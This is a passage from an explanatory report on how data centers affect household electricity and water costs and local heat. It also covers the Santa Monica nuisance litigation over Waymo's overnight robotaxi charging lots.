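The equation controls for population, economic output, region and year. It also holds household sales fixed, so any change in revenue is a change in price. The estimate of b is −0.035, which the paper describes as a 3.5 percent fall in household prices for each doubling of capacity, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. But doubling capacity raises its natural logarithm by 0.69, not 1, so the fall is closer to 2.4 percent. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimated effect is about half as large.

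Nearly all of the estimated reduction in household electricity prices depends on using highway length as an instrument for data center capacity. Without it, comparisons within a state or region show almost no effect. Highway length predicts capacity only weakly over the full decade, with a test statistic of 7.9 where researchers usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues use a confidence interval that allows for this. Large states also tend to have longer highway networks, and the main model does not control for land area, which affects the cost of running lines to homes. The study gives good reason to doubt that data centers generally raised household prices before 2025, but weaker support for a reduction of any particular size.

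The team warns that the effect could reverse. Gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, so new equipment may now cost more than the equipment already on the grid. Utilities could also build for data centers that never use the power.

Other studies get different answers. A Rutgers study compared places before and after a data center opened and found no robust increase in bills. *Rising Electricity Rates*, the think tank NCEA's summary of a University of Southern California study, reports a small increase. *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci, 2026) finds a much larger one.

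| Study | Places compared | Period | Household prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States | 2015–2024 | 3.5% lower for each doubling of capacity |
| Rutgers | ZIP codes and utility territories in 24 states | 2014–2024 | No clear change in monthly bills |
| University of Southern California, via NCEA | Utilities | 2015–2025 | 0.62% higher for each doubling of capacity |
| Scalera and colleagues | Utility territories | Since the AI boom began | 4% higher for each hyperscale data center |

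The studies with the highest and lowest estimates both use fiber routes to explain where data centers went, so the instrument is unlikely to be the whole reason they differ. Scalera and colleagues focus on the AI boom, when new data centers were larger and spare capacity was shrinking. They also find that nonprofit ownership may soften price increases. This conflicts with the Southern California study, which finds increases mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, both of which are nonprofit.

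### Scarce capacity in the mid-Atlantic

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale market for 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. All winning plants in an area get the same price, so when capacity is scarce, customers pay more for old plants as well as new ones.

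PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day to $269.92 in June 2025 and $329.17 for the following year, according to a filing by the Joint Consumer Advocates (2026). Capacity for a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of peak demand would cost about $21 a year at the first price and $240 at the last. Some customers don't pay the full increase because their utilities own power plants or have separate contracts.

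PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes much of the cost to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. Utility Dive also reported that about $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction related to data centers that had not yet been built.

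High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, though they should attract more. For now, customers are mostly paying more for existing plants. The July auction secured 138,318 megawatts, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026), but only about 525 of those megawatts came from new or upgraded plants, according to Power Magazine.

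Some analysts blame PJM more than the data centers. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells energy data, and the estimate depends on the firm's own reconstruction of the model. Both explanations can be partly right. If supply is tight, removing either the data centers or the errors could lower the price sharply, so the two estimates can overlap and should not be added together.

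Capacity charges linked to data centers came to $10.48 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 percent of PJM's total wholesale cost, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and pays an average share would pay about $9 a month toward these charges. The total wholesale cost rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour from a year earlier. The data center charges would explain at most about 28 percent of that increase, assuming they were zero in 2025.

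The $10.48 leaves out data centers' effect on the price of energy itself. When demand rises, grid operators turn to plants that cost more to run, and the most expensive one sets the price. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated the power system hour by hour with and without data centers. They estimate that data centers raised wholesale energy prices by 2 to 6 percent nationally. In the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 percent. Energy makes up about half of the retail price of electricity, so the national increase would add roughly 1 to 3 percent to a bill. The long-term effect may be smaller, because utilities can respond by building plants, which the simulation does not allow.

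### Paying for new transmission lines

PJM also spreads the cost of major transmission lines across its territory. For the highest-voltage projects, it divides half the cost among zones according to their electricity demand and the other half according to a model of whose power will flow through each line.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, is challenging this formula before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission. In *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules*, the office says PJM assigned Maryland $2 billion of the cost of a $22 billion set of projects needed overwhelmingly for data centers, many of them in other states. It estimates that the average Maryland household will pay $345 over ten years, or nearly $3 a month. These figures come from one party to the dispute, and a transmission line can also make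 power more reliable for people who did not cause the need for it.

The advocate wants PJM to charge the zones where the data centers are located. That would protect Maryland, but it could move the cost to households in Virginia unless Virginia's regulators assigned it to the data centers. The advocate also proposes that FERC charge data centers directly, which would avoid this problem.

In Texas, data centers may raise household electricity costs more through wholesale prices than through transmission charges. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects that would add 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030. In their main case, household costs between May and October would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 68 percent of the increase coming from wholesale prices and 32 percent from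 transmission charges. A household using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $20 more each month. Under different weather, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

These results assume that developers build everything they have announced. The wholesale part of the increase was 0.76 cents with three-quarters of the planned demand and 1.12 cents with all of it, so the last quarter accounted for nearly a third of the total. Kay and colleagues found that data centers had so far raised prices in Texas by less than $1 per megawatt-hour (0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour), probably because the state had built so much new supply.

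Building gas plants beside the data centers would cut the total increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents in the Texas model, but it would put more exhaust near the host communities.

### How prices could fall and costs still rise

The evidence of falling prices and the evidence from PJM mostly cover different years. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, while PJM's first large capacity increase took effect in June 2025. National retail prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2021 to 2024, then rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation in 2025 (Storrow, 2026, *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*).

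The effect of demand on electricity prices also varies by region. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also linked growing demand with smaller price increases, except in PJM. A utility with spare plants and lines can gain from a new customer, while one that is short of both has to buy more at a high price. Even on a single bill, the local network's cost per kilowatt-hour can fall while the capacity charge rises.

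Watten and colleagues compare states within the same region and year, so their method would also miss much of a cost that PJM spreads across its territory. If PJM's auction raises bills in both Virginia and a neighboring state with few data centers, the difference between the two states' bills hardly changes. The team tested for effects on neighboring states and found nothing statistically significant, but the highway instrument was so weak in that test that the result rules out very little.

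For a household in PJM in 2026, the auction figures are the better guide, and they suggest higher bills. In a region with spare capacity, a new data center could still lower household bills if it stays long enough and pays its share of grid costs.

### The risk of paying for unused plants

Power plants and transmission lines last for decades, but a developer can cancel a data center within months. If the utility has already built plants or lines for it, the remaining customers may have to pay for them, as in the last row of the example.

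Forecasts of data centers' electricity demand have already proved unstable. PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts of capacity to cover a shortfall caused largely by data centers. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts estimated that the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had signed long contracts for the full amount, someone would have had to pay for capacity that PJM might not need.

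PJM's regular auctions carry a similar risk because they also rely on forecasts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. However, leaving out data centers that do open would cause a power shortage unless they arranged their own supply. Bowring therefore proposes that data centers either contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

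### Tariffs, minimum bills and company pledges

Utilities have traditionally financed new connections through the rates existing customers pay. The Dallas Fed notes that this works for gradual growth but not for a data center that uses as much power as a small city. A large-load tariff sets separate terms for such customers. It may require a deposit, a long contract or a minimum bill that the customer owes even if it uses less power than planned. Watten and colleagues report that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have sought such commitments.

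In the earlier example, suppose the data center agrees to pay 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2 TWh a year, or $180 million, and guarantees 80 percent of that. If it never opens, it still owes $144 million a year, which more than covers the $100 million the utility spent on its behalf. Other customers would pay 9.6 cents instead of 11. But if the guarantee lasts 15 years and the utility needs 40 to recover its costs, other customers still bear the risk for the last 25. The guarantee also protects them only while the data center's owner is solvent.

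Tariffs like these are too new to judge from customers' bills, and regulators already see gaps. In Wisconsin, the companies supplying a Microsoft data center campus say their agreements will keep its grid costs off other customers' bills. The state's Public Service Commission called the agreements an improvement but "far from fully responsive" to FERC's concerns about shifting costs, Utility Dive reported.

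A state tariff also cannot undo PJM's regional charges. Maryland can set terms for data centers within its borders, but not for those in Virginia that help create the need for a new line. According to White & Case, FERC ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or change how customers above 50 megawatts connect to the grid and pay for upgrades. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that advocates from five states responded that the order to PJM failed to settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network.

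Seven technology companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026, promising to pay for the power delivery upgrades that their data centers need. They could keep that promise and still raise other customers' bills by competing with them for scarce power. Bowring says that fully protecting customers is impossible under PJM's current rules, because all customers buy capacity in the same auction. Paying for upgrades would also leave most of the increase in the Texas model in place, because that part comes from wholesale prices.

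### Why the host town may pay no more

Regulators usually set one household rate for a utility's whole territory, even though wholesale prices can rise more near a data center. The Southern California study found that new data centers raised congestion costs at nearby points on the grid by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour. But utilities normally average such costs across all their customers, so the local increase barely shows on a bill.

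Rutgers' comparison of ZIP codes shows how hard it is to find a purely local effect on electricity bills. Bills averaged about $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center. When the comparison included only places whose bills had been similar before the data center opened, the difference fell to $0.90 and was not statistically significant. Across utility territories, the level at which regulators set rates, bills were an estimated $0.35 higher or $2.00 lower, depending on whether larger utilities were given more weight. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

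Customers in a host town with its own small utility can pay much more, because fewer people share the cost. If a data center adds $10 million a year to other customers' bills, each pays an average of $5 more a year at a utility with 2 million customers, but $500 more at a local cooperative with 20,000.

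## Water use and waste heat

Water systems are more like small electricity cooperatives than regional grids, because each serves a limited area and can rarely import water from far away. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, compared with roughly 3,000 power utilities, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). How a data center gets rid of its heat largely determines whether it strains the local water system.

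### Evaporative, dry and liquid cooling

"Liquid cooling" refers only to how heat leaves the chips, through a closed loop that loses hardly any liquid. Most of the water use depends on how the outdoor equipment then releases that heat, so a site with liquid-cooled chips can still need a great deal of water. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has a closed loop but has also secured 8 million gallons of water a day for the hottest weather. Liquid cooling helps reduce water use indirectly, because the liquid can be warmer than the air that older servers need, so outdoor air alone can cool it for more of the year.

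Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water into vapor. Each liter absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours as it evaporates, so removing 100 megawatts of heat for a day evaporates about 940,000 gallons. Cooling towers must take in more than that, because some water has to be drained before its minerals build up. If a quarter of the intake is drained, the towers take in about 1.25 million gallons a day.

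Dry cooling blows outdoor air across coils and uses almost no water, but it works worst on hot days, when it needs more electricity for fans and chillers. The extra fans also add noise. Han and colleagues cite company statements that evaporative cooling uses 25 to 35 percent less electricity than dry cooling, especially in summer. The gap can be much smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, a mostly dry-cooled data center used about 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same computing than the same company's evaporative site.

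Hybrid systems use dry cooling for most of the year and add water when it is hot. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical ranges for all three.

| Outdoor cooling | Water per kilowatt-hour of computing | Electricity on hot days |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 2.0–4.0 liters | Lowest |
| Hybrid | 0.3–1.5 liters | In between |
| Dry | Almost none | Highest |

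Dry cooling moves some water use to the power plants that supply the extra electricity it needs. That water is mostly not drinking water, so switching to dry cooling still reduces demand on the town's treatment plant.

### A small yearly share and a large peak

A data center's withdrawal is all the water it takes in, and its consumption is the part that evaporates. Data centers consume about 75 percent of what they withdraw, compared with about 12 percent for public water users on average. Consumption matters most to people downstream, who depend on the water that returns to the river. Withdrawal on the hottest day matters more for pipes and treatment plants, because the system has to deliver every gallon whether or not it evaporates.

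An ordinary water user's highest daily use is about 1.5 to 2.5 times its average. For data centers this ratio, called the peaking factor, often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10. For example, a campus with a peaking factor of 10 might connect to a treatment plant that serves a town of 20,000 people and can produce 4 million gallons a day.

| Million gallons a day | Average day | Hottest day |
|---|---|---|
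| Town | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Campus | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Campus's share | 5% | 23% |

The campus uses 5 percent of the water over the year. On an average day, the plant runs at about half its capacity. On the hottest day, it falls 400,000 gallons short of demand, whereas without the campus it would have 600,000 gallons to spare.

The town could enlarge the plant for roughly $10 million to $40 million per million gallons of daily capacity, based on national cost estimates by Han and colleagues. If the town's 8,000 households paid for a million gallons of daily capacity, it would cost them $1,250 to $5,000 each. The campus could instead fill a 4-million-gallon tank in cooler weather, which would cover the shortfall for ten such days, or switch to dry cooling, which would draw more power just when the grid is busiest.

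Yearly totals hide how much peak water capacity data centers need. *Estimating data center water use* (2026), a review, found only one study that had quantified it. Amazon says its planned data center in Covington, Georgia, will use water for cooling only 6 percent of the year, or about 22 days (Oladimeji, *AWS Plans Data Center in Covington, Georgia*, 2026). Those will presumably be the days when everyone else uses the most water. The city has approved a $100 million agreement with Amazon for a water treatment and cooling facility, WSB-TV reported.

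Few small water systems have much spare capacity. In a 2006 federal survey, the latest available, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 840,000 gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. That figure has probably not changed much, because towns usually add capacity only as their populations grow. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day.

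### Ten sites compared

Akinade and colleagues propose an index that compares a data center's peak water consumption with the most its host utility can deliver in a day:

index = (average withdrawal / utility capacity) × share consumed × peaking factor

For the campus in the example, this gives (0.1 / 4.0) × 0.75 × 10, or 19 percent. But the plant would have to deliver the full million gallons, which is 25 percent of its capacity. The index understates the burden on pipes and treatment plants because it counts only the water that evaporates.

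Across ten US sites, the index ranges from 0.2 percent at a Google data center in Henderson, Nevada, to 134 percent at Meta's Lebanon campus. Henderson scores low because it belongs to the huge Southern Nevada water system. The Lebanon figure compares the completed campus's future water use with the utility's current capacity. On a peak day, the campus will evaporate about 6.2 million of the 8 million gallons it takes in, while the utility can now deliver about 4.6 million. Indiana is adding 25 million gallons a day of supply for the area by 2031. Measured against that new supply, the index falls to 25 percent. The campus may be unable to run at full capacity until the new supply arrives.

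The other scores are less precise than they appear, because six of the ten peaking factors are assumed. The paper also forecasts that several sites will outgrow their utilities around 2030. It assumes that each site's demand will rise 13 percent a year, in line with national data center electricity use, and that its utility will add no capacity. Much of the national growth will come from new sites, so the national rate is a poor basis for forecasting demand at an existing one.

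Northern Virginia is a more useful comparison. More than 290 data centers in the Potomac River basin consume about 15 million gallons of water on a peak day, nearly twice what Lebanon will withdraw. But the three utilities serving the region can deliver more than 800 million gallons a day, so the data centers' peak use is only about 1.9 percent of that capacity.

A town beside a full river can still lack enough treated water. The Columbia River could supply far more data centers than anyone will build in The Dalles, Oregon, but Google was using about a third of the city's water supply by 2024, and the city plans to enlarge a reservoir in a national forest.

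### Newton County's 33 percent

Akinade and colleagues also write that water rates in Newton County, Georgia, will rise 33 percent over two years as customers absorb the cost of infrastructure upgrades, and they present this as a burden from data centers. Tan reported the same figure in a July 2025 New York Times article, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, citing Blair Northen, the mayor of Mansfield, a small town in the county. Northen compared it with the usual increase of 2 percent a year. Tan does not say how much of the increase is due to data centers.

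Newton County and the City of Covington's water plan, *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), lists expected demand by company, including two Meta sites code-named Morning Hornet and Baymare. The Covington News reported that Baymare was the name of a $42 billion data center project that Morning Hornet later took over. The figures below come from one of the plan's high-demand scenarios.

| Million gallons a day, on average | 2025 | 2030 | Share of the increase |
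|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 19.9 | 27.6 | 100% |
| Two Meta sites | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Project Lighthouse, whose user the plan does not name | 0.3 | 2.5 | 29% |

Data centers account for about 35 percent of the expected growth in demand if Project Lighthouse is a data center, and about 6 percent if it isn't. The rest comes from new residents, a planned electric vehicle factory and other developments. Even the higher share would not mean that data centers caused 35 percent of the rate increase, since rates also have to cover repairs, inflation and existing debts. The available figures don't show how much of the 33 percent increase is due to data centers, but they don't support blaming data centers for all of it.

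Meta's share of current water use depends on which total it is measured against. The plan implies less than 3 percent in 2025, while the head of the county's water and sewerage authority told Tan it was about 10 percent. Both figures can be right because the plan's total covers all the water the county's plants produce, including sales to neighboring counties, while the 10 percent figure implies a total of about 5 million gallons a day, which is probably what the authority sells to its own customers.

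Future projects could add much more. Nine companies had recently applied to build data centers in the county, some asking for as much as 6 million gallons of water a day. The authority planned to upgrade its water recycling plants for more than $250 million, or about $2,100 per county resident if developers paid none of it. Tan reported that the county was on track for a water deficit by 2030. In the plan, a deficit occurs that early only in the high-demand scenarios, and in the low-demand scenario average supply is sufficient until about 2045.

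The dry taps in the article's headline are a separate problem. Beverly and Jeff Morris use a private well 1,000 feet from Meta's site, and it began to clog with sediment months after construction started in 2018. They suspect the construction work, not the cooling. A study that Meta commissioned called it "unlikely" that the data center had affected the groundwater. Nobody tested the well before construction, so there is no baseline for comparison. The couple cannot afford the $25,000 for a new well.

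### Who pays for pipes and reservoirs

Data centers usually pay for the pipes that connect them to the water system. The costs of shared projects such as reservoirs are harder to divide, and experts interviewed for *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* (Willson, 2026) said the effect on household bills is unclear. Columbus, Ohio, raised water rates 18 percent this year and has at least 130 data centers in its metropolitan area, but they use only a small percentage of its drinking water. The city is also expanding its water system because of drought forecasts, population growth and a semiconductor plant.

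In Botetourt County, Virginia, Google has agreed to pay all water costs at its planned campus, including new pipes and pumps. The campus could use 2 million gallons a day at first and 8 million later. The county and its utility acknowledge in their agreement that this could limit supplies for other customers, and the county will contribute up to $300 million toward finding new supplies. Officials expect the campus's taxes to cover the cost, but that will work only if the campus stays open long enough. Shaolei Ren, a co-author of both *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* and the June 2026 paper with the ten-site index, told Willson that water infrastructure lasts 50 or 60 years and a data center 15 or 20.

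### The comparison with farming

Defenders of data centers point out that farms use far more water. Crop irrigation accounts for about 43 percent of US water withdrawals. Han and colleagues estimate that if data centers use water as intensively in 2030 as in 2024, they could account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from public water systems alone. A Virginia state study found that most existing sites use less than 7 million gallons a year, about as much as a large office building, though WSB-TV notes that the largest proposed sites could use that in a few days.

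The comparison is a good answer to complaints about a river or aquifer that farms also use. The campus in the worked example withdraws 36.5 million gallons a year, about as much as 56 acres irrigated with two feet of water a year (about 650,000 gallons per acre). If the campus replaced a larger irrigated farm, total withdrawals would fall.

Most farms pump untreated water from their own wells or canals, so reducing farm water use generally does not resolve complaints about the town's treatment plant, because it frees no capacity there on the hottest day. Where a data center replaces fields watered only by rain, there is no irrigation water to save.

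### Google in Uruguay and Chile

Google planned a data center in Uruguay that would have used about 7.6 million liters (2 million gallons) of drinking water a day, enough to supply about 24,500 people at average US household use. The country then had its worst drought in seven decades, and the plan met public opposition. Akinade and colleagues report that Google redesigned the site to use air cooling. This removed most of the demand for drinking water but increased electricity use. Because the dispute was about drinking water during a shortage, national comparisons with farming would have done little to reassure opponents.

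In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly overturned Google's permit for a planned data center in Cerrillos. Southern Nevada went further and banned evaporative cooling in new developments, so operators there have to use cooling that consumes more power.

### Do data centers heat their surroundings?

Evaporative cooling releases much of a data center's heat in water vapor, which may not warm the air until it condenses far away. Dry cooling releases the heat directly as hot air, so a design that saves water may warm the immediate area more.

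A 2026 study co-authored by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge claims that data centers substantially warm the land around them, an effect it calls the "data heat island." According to Word In Black, the study examined 20 years of surface temperatures around 6,000 data centers in rural areas. Temperatures rose by an average of 3.6°F after a data center opened, and by as much as 16.4°F at some sites, with the effect extending up to 6.2 miles. Word In Black says the sites were all in the United States, but Pew Research Center counted only a little over 3,000 working data centers there in February 2026, so the sample probably includes other countries.

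A rise in surface temperature measured by satellite can come from a change in land cover rather than waste heat. Plants cool the ground by shading it and evaporating water, while roofs and pavement heat up in the sun. Building a data center on a field would therefore raise the surface temperature even if the computers never ran. Some campuses cover large areas of former farmland, including about 1,200 acres at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and about 900 acres each at Meta and Google sites in Nebraska, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid.

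A rough calculation shows how much waste heat could contribute. A circle with a radius of 6.2 miles covers about 314 million square meters, and each square meter of ground radiates about 5.4 watts more for every degree Celsius it warms:

warming in °C = heat output in watts / (314 million × 5.4)

The average US hyperscale site draws about 23 megawatts, and spreading all of its heat over a circle with a six-mile radius gives about 0.02°F of warming. The same calculation gives about 1.3°F for the New Carlisle campus at its full 1,240 megawatts. The real warming should be smaller, because the formula ignores the heat that wind carries away. Within half a mile of the average site, the formula gives nearly 4°F, so waste heat could have a noticeable effect close to the fence, but it is very unlikely to explain an average site's effect six miles away.

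Paving the campus does not explain that either, because even a 1,200-acre campus covers only about 1.5 percent of the circle. Roads, warehouses and houses built in the same years are a more plausible cause of warming that far out.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing data centers with warehouses of similar size, built at the same time on similar land. They could also check whether the temperature rose when builders cleared the site or when the computers started running. To learn what neighbors feel, they would need to measure air temperature upwind and downwind of the data center, because the surface of a sunlit road can be far hotter than the air above it.

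## Robotaxi depots in cities

A robotaxi depot uses far less power and water than a large data center, and its electric cars have no exhaust. But unlike a data center, which can be hundreds of miles from its users, a depot has to be near its riders, and in a city that usually means near homes.

### Why operators want depots near riders

The deadhead miles that a fleet drives to and from its depot are easy to calculate:

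depot miles per day = cars × round trips per car × 2 × distance to the depot

Suppose a fleet has 60 cars and each makes two round trips to the depot a day. If the depot is 2 miles from the area where the cars work, these trips total 60 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 miles a day. If it is 12 miles away, they total 2,880. The times below assume an average speed of 20 miles per hour.

| | Depot 2 miles away | Depot 12 miles away |
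|---|---|---|
| Depot driving, whole fleet | 480 miles a day | 2,880 miles a day |
| Depot driving, each car | 8 miles a day | 48 miles a day |
| Time lost, each car | 24 minutes a day | 2 hours 24 minutes a day |
| Cars passing the depot gate | 240 a day | 240 a day |

With the farther depot, the fleet loses an extra 120 hours of service a day. If each car can work 20 hours a day, the operator would need about six more cars to carry the same number of riders. If an empty mile costs 50 cents in electricity, tires and wear, the extra driving also costs about $440,000 a year. The operator could therefore spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on higher rent or quieter equipment at the nearer site and still save money.

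The same number of cars pass the gate at either site. Moving the depot farther out shifts the noise from one set of neighbors to another and adds 2,400 miles of traffic a day to the streets in between. The move helps overall only if fewer people live beside the new site or are less exposed to the noise there.

Batteries make a depot's distance more important. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on managing robotaxi fleets, describes an operator's options for an empty car: it can wait, drive to a district where riders are more likely, or return to the depot to charge. The best choice depends partly on how much charge is left and how far away the depot is. The Jaguar I-PACE that Waymo uses has a range of roughly 250 miles, so a round trip to a depot 12 miles away uses about a tenth of a full battery.

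California's data put Waymo's share of empty miles at 47.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but do not separate out depot trips. Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company owned by Amazon, drove empty for 56.7 percent of its roughly 76,400 miles in June, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, a tracker of state filings. That is about 3.2 empty miles per completed trip. Roughly half were "dispatch" miles, presumably driven to collect passengers. The rest, about 1.7 miles per trip, include waiting and repositioning as well as depot trips, so they are an upper limit on depot driving.

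A rough estimate suggests that depot distance could greatly affect how far Waymo's cars drive empty. They drove 16 million empty miles in that quarter. Divided among the roughly 2,100 cars Waymo has around San Francisco and Los Angeles, that is about 80 miles per car a day. Two round trips a day to a depot 12 miles away would account for more than half of those miles, while the same trips to a depot 2 miles away would account for a tenth.

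Conventional ride-hailing cars also cover almost half their mileage without a passenger, according to Streetsblog California (2026). But their drivers generally take them home at night, to thousands of driveways and curbs. A robotaxi fleet returns to a few lots, so the same amount of overnight parking causes much more disturbance near those lots.

### How the Santa Monica dispute began

In October 2023, Santa Monica issued permits for two charging lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, which the charging company Voltera Power would operate. According to Waymo's later complaint, as reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, the permits described an automated charging facility for a ride-hailing company's autonomous fleet, open 24 hours, with light cleaning and maintenance on site. Waymo's cars began using the lots in November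 2024.

Many of the cars reached the lots through 12th Court, a narrow alley near apartments. Residents reported humming motors, clunks as cars crossed manhole covers, workers' voices, and flashing lights that turned the street into a "mini-Las Vegas." Some said they were woken by "12, 24, 40, or even 85 consecutive beeps" as cars reversed. Waymo counted more than 40 complaints to the city from at least 15 people.

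The best evidence of harm comes from sworn statements that the city filed in court. In one, Victoria Benchuk said that the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week, and that he had not had this trouble before the lot opened. ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026) reported that another resident, Paula Achter, said she had changed her sleeping habits and moved her work to a different part of her apartment. Achter also suspected that a "Waymo frequency" had driven away the birds. That is only a guess, but residents can observe directly how often a child wakes up.

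During 2025, Waymo added landscaping, put up barriers against light and sound, altered traffic flow and stopped vacuuming cars between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. It also said that new software, developed in consultation with federal regulators, had cut reverse-beeping noise by more than 90 percent. If that figure refers to sound energy, each beep would seem about half as loud, and a sleeping neighbor might still hear it.

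According to Waymo's complaint, the city acknowledged in September that noise complaints had "subsided" and said that cars could still charge overnight. But late on November 2, dozens of cars lined up along the full length of the alley and into one of the lots, and attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. The city worried that the queue could have blocked an ambulance or fire engine.

On November 18 the city council voted 6–0 to demand an end to all operations between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., calling the lots a public nuisance. Waymo kept operating past the November 26 deadline. On December 10 the city sent a list of ten demands, including no queuing in alleys, no exterior lights during charging and only one car entering at a time. It also wanted to restrict overnight driving within half a mile of the lots. A strict version of that restriction could have made it impossible to run the depots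 overnight, even without a formal closure.

The city says Waymo repeatedly declined changes short of a shutdown. Waymo says the city would not authorize simple improvements to the site and objected when Waymo used an alley, though the city's transportation department had asked it to. If Waymo is right about the alley, the city helped cause one of the problems it later took to court.

Waymo released another update on December 15 to turn off lights during charging and reduce queues. It sued the city two days later, asking the court to declare its overnight operations lawful. The city filed its own claim on December 24, asking the court to declare the lots a nuisance and stop the overnight work.

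### What counts as a public nuisance

California law defines a nuisance broadly to include anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property in a way that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of their lives or homes. A nuisance is public if it affects a neighborhood or a considerable number of people at once, even if some suffer more than others. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. They ask whether an ordinary person would find it seriously annoying, and whether the harm outweighs the usefulness of the activity.

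The nuisance test does not depend on a decibel limit. Waymo argues that the city never cited it for a violation and never produced evidence that the lots exceeded noise standards. That weakens the city's case but is not a complete defense, because a series of beeps can wake people repeatedly without producing a high average sound level. But a company cannot tell from the test alone how many beeps are too many before it opens a depot.

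Waymo also blames some of the trouble on residents. It says that one person deliberately caused about 15 percent of the congestion incidents by blocking entrances, and that vandalism and harassment led to 53 police reports. Even if this is true, roughly 85 percent of the congestion incidents had other causes.

Santa Monicans for Renters' Rights, a local political group, backed the city against Waymo in a letter filed with the court in February 2026, as FOX 11's *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026) reported. In June, a judge refused to let the owner of the lots join the case as a defendant, according to MyNewsLA's *Judge Denies Santa Monica Landlord a Spot in Waymo Litigation* (2026).

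### The injunction and the balance of harms

On July 27, 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips ordered Waymo to stop operating the two lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until trial. This was a preliminary injunction, which a judge can issue before hearing the full evidence. The judge has to estimate which side will probably win and which would suffer more before trial.

California courts give a government an advantage at this stage if it is enforcing an ordinance that provides for injunctions. Once a city shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the two harms directly.

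Phillips found that the city had a reasonable probability of winning, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). He accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic. But he wrote that the efforts had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance" (quoted in Casuso, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*, 2026).

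Hall (2026), in *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*, reported that in balancing the harms, the court gave weight to Waymo's ability to keep offering rides at night with cars charged during the day. The residents had no equivalent alternative, since they could not easily sleep during the day instead.

Daytime charging still takes cars out of service when more people want rides. Suppose 60 cars each have to move an hour of charging from the night into the 17 hours when the lots may open. On average, between three and four of them, or about 6 percent, would be unavailable at any moment during those hours. On these numbers, the loss would not shut down the service. The operator could make it up with a few extra cars, or charge at a more distant depot and accept more deadhead miles.

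Waymo said the harm was much greater. MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reports that the company called the lots "a vital charging hub" and said thousands of riders were already feeling the effects. Waymo asked Phillips to suspend the injunction while it appealed, and he refused on August 7. He said the request relied mainly on a statement by a marketing employee that appeared to be hearsay. Waymo presumably has detailed records of its rides and charging, so it should have been able to offer better evidence if the closure was preventing many trips.

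### Whether the permits protect Waymo

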